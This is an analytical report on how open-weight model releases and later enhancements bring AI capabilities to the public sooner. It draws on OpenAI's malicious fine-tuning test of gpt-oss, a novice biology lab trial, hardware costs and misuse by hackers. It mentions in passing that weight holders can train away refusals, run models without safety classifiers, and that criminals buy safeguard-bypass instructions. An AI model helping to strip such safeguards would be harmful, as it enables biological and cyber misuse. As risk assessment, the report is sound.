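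- Sampling many answers means giving the model the same task repeatedly and choosing the best attempt, by running a test, taking a vote or using a second model trained to grade answers.

Sampling works best when a program can recognise success. If a model completes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 5%, a user needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If fine-tuning raises *p* to 30%, nine are enough.

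The first two kinds change the weights, so they require a copy of the weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. The other three also work on closed models. People with the weights can train away a model's refusals, which gives them access to abilities it already has.

### Measuring an enhancement in training computation

One enhancement may add ten points on a mathematics test and another may halve the errors on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing them, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

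1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with computation *C*.
2. Measure its performance *p\** with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that would reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer's developers fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. The fine-tuning processed about 260 million fragments of text and took roughly 10^19 operations, about 0.1% of the 1.5×10^22 that EleutherAI had used to train GPT-J. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken 3.1×10^23 operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Because it did better than a model trained with about 20 times as much computation as GPT-J, the gain on these tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training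 computation.

The gain depends heavily on the task. On question answering, Toolformer beat a version of Meta's OPT trained with about seven times as much computation as GPT-J, so the gain was equivalent to at least a sevenfold increase in training computation. On translation it hardly improved, even though it could use a translation tool. GPT-3 and OPT differ from GPT-J in more than size, so the comparisons also reflect those other differences.

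Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other enhancements:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times higher |
| 100 answers and a grading model | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Agent software that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times higher |
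| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements examined gave a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats these figures and suggests that policy may need to anticipate such improvements.

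The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the computation, which would be better at nearly everything. It is unclear how much several enhancements add when combined, so their gains can't be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models than in the original experiments.

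### Gains on newer models

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it is less sensitive to improvements on one narrow skill. Epoch AI's table of scores and training computation allows a similar calculation for later models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the model with 405 billion parameters used 4.8 times as much training computation as the one with 70 billion and scored 3.5 points higher. R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3, nearly twice that difference, so its gain corresponds to about 20 times the computation. From the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest, 32 times the computation added 13.5 points. At that rate, R1's gain corresponds to about 6 times the computation.

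| Original model | Modified model | Time between them | Gain on the ECI | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | Stable Beluga 2 | 2 days | 3.2 points | 2 times the computation |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 days | 6.7 points | 6 to 20 times |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | Qwen3-235B, July version | 87 days | 6.1 points | 5 to 15 times |

The first estimate uses the Llama 2 family, in which going from 13 to 70 billion parameters took five times the computation and added 7.9 points. The other two assume that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models would have improved with scale as Llama 3.1 did, which may be wrong. Epoch AI gives the same training computation for both versions of Qwen3-235B, so Alibaba's gain probably came from better tuning. The margins of error overlap in all three rows, and chance could explain much of the smallest gain.

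Stable Beluga 2 is the only one of the three that an outside company made. The British company Stability AI built it on Llama 2-70B and published it two days after Meta released that model. It scored 116.35, compared with 113.14 for Llama 2-70B. Up to May 2026, it appears to be the only model built by modifying another organisation's weights to have scored highest among open models on the ECI. Epoch AI scores few derivative models, so the index could have missed others.

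Since then, the companies that own the base models have made the most visible improvements. After R1, a new model took the open lead on the ECI three times before the end of 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 in May, Alibaba's updated Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December. Each was a new version of a model family that was already public. V3.2 scored 13.3 points higher than the original V3 of a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 27% more training computation. Much of that year's rise in the capability anyone can obtain therefore came from better training of existing model families, so it is hard to say which release provided it.

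### What later training adds, and who can add it

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two effects that can look the same in a rising benchmark score. Elicitation makes a model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, while creation extends what it can do. A capability that only needs eliciting became public with the base model, although using it may have been slow and expensive at first.

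For tasks that a model carries out in many steps with tools, recent evidence favours the view that further training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models with only light agent software solve many such tasks. Given enough attempts, they often solve more of them than the versions that their developers trained further. The extra training mainly raised the chance of success on any one attempt. It is still unclear whether heavier reinforcement learning does more than this.

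If repeated attempts generally raise the success rate, a benchmark that allows one attempt per task understates the capability a release makes public. The difference matters most for tasks with a clear test of success, such as getting a program to crash, because the user can keep trying until an attempt works. It matters less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or when a failed attempt has consequences.

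How much outsiders can gain also depends on how well the developer has already tuned its model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving AI agents open base models to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 had a weighted average score of about 17% with either of two agent programs, while the developers' tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Agents running on three open-weight models, GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored between 7.2% and 9.3%, close to or below the untuned models. Most of the models the agents tuned scored below 25% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, which is worse than guessing.

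*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a larger study from five months later, reports better results on the basic work. Agents completed the whole process in 1,338 runs and on average improved on the base model on all seven benchmarks. In one run, an agent raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 10% to 65% within four hours. Base models often do badly on such tests because they haven't learned to answer questions in the expected form, so the first hours of tuning bring the easiest gains. Together the two studies suggest that crude tuning is now cheap and largely automatic, but that matching a good developer's tuning still takes skill. Agents newer than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, have probably narrowed the gap.

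People with the weights can also combine tuning with agent software in ways that are harder with a closed model. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model's success rate was 20.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher when researchers applied reinforcement learning with the agent software already in place than when they added the software afterwards, as users of closed models usually have to. A short period of extra training with the software recovered only part of the difference.

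Fine-tuning can also build the benefit of agent software into a model's weights. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports experiments in which a model fine-tuned on its own successful runs kept the improvement after researchers removed the software, although this depended on the model's size. If someone published the improved weights, other people would get the gain without rebuilding the software.

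### The derivative models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main record of what people make from published weights. By April 2024 it hosted 631,866 models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million, more than three times as many. It traces family trees from base models to four kinds of derivative:

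- fine-tuned models;
- quantised models, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware;
- adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users load alongside the original model;
- merged models, which combine the weights of several others.

One family, which descends from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 derivatives, many of them from independent developers.

These totals are a poor measure of how much the floor rises. A quantised copy lets more people use an existing capability, but it is at best as capable as the original. Many derivatives also start from models far below the frontier. The sample of several hundred models in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) includes 14 derivatives of Google's Gemma 2B, 12 of GPT-2 and 7 of the smallest Qwen3 base model. The largest of these three base models has 2.5 billion parameters. A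 thousand variants of such models would not raise the public capability floor, although some may be the best available tool for a narrow job.

The counts also miss an unknown number of descendants. The same study treats the base model that an uploader declares on Hugging Face as the most reliable evidence of a model's origin, but uploaders can leave that field empty, and companies that modify a model for their own use don't have to upload it.

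Derivatives can form chains when one developer fine-tunes another's fine-tuned model, and the provenance study gives examples with three rounds. Downloads seem to go mostly to models nearer the start of a chain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from the original.

Download counts track file requests more closely than users. A test system that downloads a model every night adds about thirty downloads a month for one user, while a hosting company may download it once and serve it to thousands of customers. Popular models also exist in many copies at different precisions, which splits their totals. Downloads can show that interest in a model is large or growing, but a model with twice as many downloads doesn't necessarily have twice as many users.

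The family trees also don't show how long a strong derivative takes to appear, but Stability AI needed two days with Llama 2, which suggests it can be very quick. Researchers often start from Chinese weights when they test a new training method. For example, the experiments with agent software and several of the low-cost reasoning projects of early 2025 all used Qwen models.

### What this does to the number of months

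Enhancements increase the capability the public gains from a release, because people get the released model plus whatever others add to it. They don't necessarily increase how much sooner the public gets that capability, since people would have added the same things to the next comparable model.

Suppose a developer publishes a base model at month 0, and a rival would have published an equal one at month *s*. A method that improves either model by the same amount becomes available at month *m*, whether or not the first release happens. The improved level is public once both a suitable model and the method exist, so the release brings it forward by

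$$A = \max(s, m) - \max(0, m)$$

With a rival three months behind, the result depends on when the method arrives:

| When the method becomes available | Improved level public with the release | Public without it | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| already available | month 0 | month 3 | 3 months |
| month 2 | month 2 | month 3 | 1 month |
| month 4 | month 4 | month 4 | none |

The advance at the improved level is never longer than the three months for the base model. If people discover the method only after the rival's model is public, the release may not advance that level at all. If developers instead have to work out the enhancement separately for each model, and this always takes the same time, the advance is still three months.

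Llama 2 is a real example. Before its release, the best open model on the ECI was LLaMA-65B, at 109.3. Llama 2-70B raised the floor by 3.8 points, and Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, which was built on it, increased the total step to 7.0. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, the next open model from another developer to reach either level was Yi-34B (117.4), which the Chinese company 01.AI published in early November 2023. Llama 2-70B and Stable Beluga 2 therefore both had holding times of about three and a half months. Stability AI's work nearly doubled the step but did not lengthen the holding time, unless 01.AI's progress depended on Meta's release.

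The larger step overstates what Llama 2 changed, because without Llama 2, Stability AI could have fine-tuned LLaMA-65B. If that had also added 3.2 points, the floor would have been 112.5 instead of 116.4, and Llama 2's contribution would have fallen back to 3.8 points. Measuring what a release adds requires comparing the new model with its enhancements to the old model with its enhancements.

Enhancements do not always improve the new and old models equally. Davidson and colleagues found that solved examples and step-by-step reasoning usually help larger models more. An enhancement that adds five points to the new model and two to the old one increases the release's contribution by three points. If the rival's model also gains less from enhancements, then without the release the highest capability levels could stay out of public reach until a better rival appears. The release would then bring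 those levels forward by more time than it does the base model's own score.

By contrast, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) reports that specialised agent software gives a weaker model an advantage, but that a stronger model with basic software tends to erase it. Someone with only last year's open model can therefore make up part of the difference with better software, so the new release adds less than a comparison of the two models with the same basic software would show. The study suggests, only as a hypothesis, that developers now train into their models much of what specialised software used to supply. This would also explain why outsiders find it harder to improve on a new model than they did in 2023.

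An enhancement can also depend on the release. For example, training on R1's answers improved Qwen and Llama models that were already public. The formula above doesn't cover this case, because the method would not have arrived at month *m* without the release. The advance then depends on when another strong model with visible reasoning would have appeared.

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows which enhancements will follow. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping a safety buffer by taking protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous. OpenAI tried to find the upper limit by fine-tuning gpt-oss for dangerous skills before release. Both approaches have to allow for gains as large as the one Alibaba got from Qwen3, about six points in three months. At the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the closed frontier took about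 six months to rise by that much.

Once a stronger open model is available, further work on an older one raises the capability anyone can obtain only if it takes the older model past the newer one. For estimating a release's advance, the buffer therefore needn't cover every improvement that people will ever make to the model. The July version of Qwen3 led the open field for about four months before DeepSeek-V3.2 passed it, and DeepSeek had come within a point of it after two. If leading open models keep being replaced that quickly, most of the improvements that count towards a release's advance will be ones that people can find and apply within a few months.

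## Tests before release and trials with users

Before publishing a model, a developer can fine-tune it, test it for dangerous abilities and compare its scores with those of models people can already download, to estimate how much more capable it is. Researchers can also estimate how much a model helps people by giving AI models to one group and not to another, then counting how many in each group complete a task. Neither result includes a date, so estimating how much sooner a release gives people a capability also requires a record of when comparable open models appeared.

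### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether a malicious actor could raise gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capability of open models.

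OpenAI assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to train an equal model from scratch. Its staff played this role by tuning one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

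| Biology test | What it asks | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | about equal | comparable to Kimi K2 | above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | find the error in a published laboratory procedure | lower | slightly above R1 | below the median expert (42%) |
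| Long-form questions | explain stages in the creation of a biological threat | lower | within the margin of error of all three | above a rough baseline of 20% |
| TroubleshootingBench | find the error in an unpublished procedure | lower | significantly higher | below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |

OpenAI's two documents disagree about which model scored higher on tacit knowledge. The study's text puts the tuned model one point above o3, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that o3 still scored highest. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3 1.2 percentage points ahead. Some of OpenAI's confidence intervals are several points wide, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that either model is better.

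OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because OpenAI did not tune the three rival models or give them web browsing. With the same treatment, they would probably have scored higher and narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the conclusion is conservative on this point.

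TroubleshootingBench is the main evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. Both the tuned and the original gpt-oss beat all three other open models on it by a statistically significant margin. In reaching its conclusion, OpenAI gives more weight to the three tests on which another open model came close. If novices mostly fail because they can't work out what went wrong in an experiment, TroubleshootingBench may matter more than those three. OpenAI built it from procedures that working scientists had used and that were not available online, so the models are also less likely to have seen the answers.

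For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the tuned model only with o3. The tuned model scored three points lower on professional-level hacking challenges, and neither model completed any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. OpenAI estimated that the tuned model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching source code offline, but they would be conspicuous on a live system. These results show that gpt-oss was behind a closed model in cybersecurity, but not how much it improved on other open models.

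Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation. It applies particularly to gpt-oss, whose larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 needs several. A release can therefore give more people a capability without raising the best score among open models.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI showed a draft of its method to three outside reviewers: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk; and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of the changes affected the results. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

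METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can't check how far gpt-oss or o3 was from High, although they can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

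METR's account also shows how much the judgement depended on one test. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. A reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test provided the same signal. o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study, so the judgement relied somewhat less on ProtocolQA.

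OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge the model's overall capability or whether releasing it was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

METR was also not asked to assess OpenAI's assumptions about the adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. OpenAI's test did not cover this case, although the start-up's additions would count towards the public capability floor. Zhang argues that developers should state their assumptions about an adversary's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run such tests. Readers could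 then see which actors a reassuring result covers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help inexperienced people do real laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave everyone the same four-hour course in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI.

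The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, but it fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059).

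So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate handicap, no effect and more than a doubling. People with AI were also more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This suggests that AI helped people start and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

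The models sometimes recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People more skilled at questioning the models might have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial doesn't show whether novices could have obtained these themselves.

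The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Closed models, open models and the missing comparison

All the models in the trial were closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Ordinary customers can't turn these classifiers off, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable open model would have helped the same participants.

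The open model Kimi K2.6 has since scored higher on the ECI than GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. A general score is only a rough guide to ability in laboratory biology, but the trial is probably more relevant to the open models of 2026 than to those available while it was running.

The control group had no AI at all, so the trial measures the benefit of having AI compared with having only the internet. That is not what a new open-weight release adds, because people could already download older models. Estimating the release's contribution would take three groups:

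| Group | What it has | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | the internet only | 10% |
| B | the internet and the best open model already available | 14% |
| C | the internet and the new open model | 16% |

Group C does six points better than group A, but the release accounts for only two of them. A trial with only groups A and C would make the release's contribution look three times as large as it is. OpenAI's study compared groups B and C, but with test questions instead of people.

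A trial with all three groups would have to be very large. If 6.6% of group B completed the core tasks and the new model multiplied that rate by 1.4, the researchers would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gain from one open model to the next would often be smaller, so detecting it would take even more people. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed, since about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in growing cells. Measuring how far people get, instead of whether they finish, should also reduce it.

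### From a score difference to months

A score difference becomes a time once we know how fast other open developers are improving on the same test. Let *s* be the new model's score, *s*₀ the best score among other developers' open models, and *r* the number of points by which those developers raise their best score each month. The advance at the new model's level is roughly

$$A \approx \frac{s - s_0}{r}$$

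A four-point lead is a two-month advance if rivals gain two points a month, and an eight-month advance if they gain half a point. At the faster pace, a four-point uncertainty in the lead makes the advance uncertain by two months, which is as long as the advance itself. The formula cannot be used when every model scores zero, as on OpenAI's simulated intrusions without hints, because there is no lead to convert and no pace to measure.

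OpenAI's testing is a partial example, because competing models appeared during it. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with the May version of R1. On SecureBio's four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than R1 with web browsing. In July, Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 and Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI then ran its own follow-up comparisons and found both competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

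If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in early June, it would have appeared to advance open biological capability, with a lead lasting one to two months. By August, other open models had reached about the same level on most of the tests, so the advance on those tests was close to zero. This estimate is rough because SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. It also excludes TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was still ahead at release. Measuring the advance there would require running later open models on the same questions to find the first that matched gpt-oss.

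Results from a user trial can be combined with the advance. If *n* people attempt a task each month and the new model raises their chance of success by Δ*p* over the best older open model, the number of extra successes before a rival catches up is about

$$n \times \Delta p \times A$$

If people make 200 attempts a month and the release raises their success rate by two percentage points, as in the invented trial, an advance of three months leads to 12 extra successes. An advance of a year leads to 48. A trial can estimate the gain, Δ*p*, but the length of the advance, *A*, has to come from the release record.

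In the trial, people with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. This difference measures how much faster individuals worked once they had the models, but not how much sooner a release made such models available.

### Tests of newer models

The gpt-oss study and the laboratory trial both date from the summer of 2025, and the models they used are now well behind the best. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own biology questions and found that they beat every expert human score. The evidence on agentic tasks, in which the model had to carry out work instead of answering questions, was strong but less conclusive. Given Hong and colleagues' results, novices may not gain as much in a laboratory as these scores suggest.

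Evaluators have also compared open models from 2026 with earlier ones. UK AISI and CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench measures how much cyber capability advanced between open models, as OpenAI's study did for biology. Neither that comparison nor AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate how dangerous the models could become after malicious fine-tuning.

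Meta's rules and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* both call for tests closer to OpenAI's, which cover modified versions of a model. But Concordia AI and Z.ai note that there are no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models yet. So a developer that repeated OpenAI's study on a 2026 model would have to decide for itself how large an advance in capability was too large.

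## Who can run released weights and who has used them

Tests and trials measure what a model does for people who can already run it, but few people own hardware that can run the largest open models. Evidence about who uses open models is also skewed, because AI companies mostly detect misuse of their own hosted services.

### How much memory the weights need

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The amount is the number of parameters *N* times the number of bytes *b* that store each one:

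$$\text{memory for weights} = N \times b$$

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, most of them stored at 4.25 bits, or 0.53 bytes. Storing all of them that way would take about 62 gigabytes, but the files take up 65 because OpenAI kept some weights at higher precision. DeepSeek's V3 family, which includes R1, has 671 billion parameters at one byte each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists in the same 4-bit format as gpt-oss.

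| Model | Parameters | Bytes each | Weights | Chips with 80 GB needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 0.53 | 62 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 family | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| the same, reduced to 4 bits | 671 billion | 0.54 | 362 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.53 | 1,490 GB | 19 |

An H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, cost about $25,000 based on Solaiman and colleagues' early-2025 prices. At that price, the chips for the last three rows would cost roughly $225,000, $125,000 and $475,000, not including servers and electricity.

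The chip counts in the table are minimums. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) notes that parameters are only part of what fills a chip's memory. The model also stores a record of the text it has processed so far, and the software needs some room. In tests for *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), gpt-oss-120b's memory use peaked at about 80 gigabytes, so it barely fits on one chip. Companies that serve many users at once need far more chips. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a DeepSeek model running on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, more than three times the minimum.

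Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next fragment may use different ones.

Smaller models need much less equipment. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026), a study of how fast open models run on personal computers, includes gpt-oss-120b on a Mac Studio desktop and a 15.9-gigabyte version of Meta's Muse Glimmer on a MacBook Pro.

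### Lower precision and rented copies

Quantisation roughly halves the memory that DeepSeek's model needs, but there is less to gain on newer models because OpenAI and Moonshot AI already publish theirs at about four bits. Compressing a model further can make it less accurate, and SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that this affects reasoning models more, which process a problem in several passes. Moonshot AI dealt with this in an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by simulating the low precision during the last stage of training. Users who compress a finished model themselves don't get that benefit.

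People who lack the hardware to run a model can rent access to a hosted copy. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and other companies were offering hosted versions within days, according to *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*, a blog post by LLM Gateway, which sells such access. Any company can run the same weights, so a customer blocked by one host can go to another. Customers of closed models have fewer such alternatives.

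Hosted open models are also cheap. AISI compared the cost of its cyber tests on open models and on the closed models they roughly equalled, using the prices that the developers advertise:

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated attack of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One simulated attack of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
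| One short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The last two rows exclude every task that the open model sometimes failed. The open model's cost advantage would be smaller on those tasks, because failed attempts also cost money.

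These prices are for hosted use, and running a private copy costs much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter it would need 11 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about $275,000 of hardware. That would pay for more than 200,000 of AISI's simulated attacks at DeepSeek's advertised price. Someone with little money who uses a leading open model is therefore probably relying on a hosted copy, which the host can monitor.

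### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the best closed models' performance to become available on a single consumer graphics card. It counted a model as fitting on a card if the card's memory could hold the weights at four bits each, plus 6.6 gibibytes for a text of 8,000 tokens and two gibibytes for software. That allows about 27 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500.

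Epoch AI then fitted one trend line through the scores of the best open models within those limits and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average lag between them. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's composite index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. For example, LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

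The shorter lag estimates probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would also explain why the lag is longest where people vote on the answers. The estimates also depend on the assumed text length. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take up 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6. The largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion parameters, and EXAONE 4.0 would be too large. Users who accept slower answers can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory.

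Epoch AI has since updated its estimate of the general lag between open and closed models, but its collection of work on open models lists no newer estimate for consumer cards. Zhang confuses the two, citing the consumer-card figure of six months to a year as the general lag. Epoch AI put the general lag at three months in 2025 and four in 2026. The best open models have grown from 671 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion since January 2025, so the extra wait for people with one gaming card may have lengthened.

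Releasing a very large model does not immediately change what someone with one gaming card can run. Kimi K3 helps this person only through a hosting service, or once someone trains a smaller model on its answers. For private use on a single card, how far a release advances capability depends on when the next equally good small model would have appeared.

### States and organisations with models of their own

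State-backed hackers could often manage without open weights, and several have opened accounts with US companies. Google found the Iranian group APT42 using Gemini to look up official email addresses and research targets' possible business partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A North Korean group, UNC2970, used Gemini to profile valuable targets.

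Some organisations can also make their own substitute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 Technology claimed in June 2026 to have developed its own version of Claude Mythos. Google (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract the abilities of AI models by questioning them. Google had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly.

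OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users had researched and refined automated phishing with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek, whose developer releases open weights (Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025)). DeepSeek also runs a hosted service, so they may not have intended to download anything.

A release adds little capability that actors like these could not get elsewhere, but it protects them from losing that capability when a company closes their accounts.

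### Criminals with money or skill

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and less error-prone. Criminals who can't get or keep an account can buy one. Axios reports that hackers buy stolen API keys, instructions for bypassing safeguards, and language models built for crime.

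A skilled individual can do a lot with closed models. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The hacker could not have gotten as much help from open weights when GPT-5.2 came out, because GLM-5.2, the open model that equals it, was released six months later.

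### Misusers with few resources

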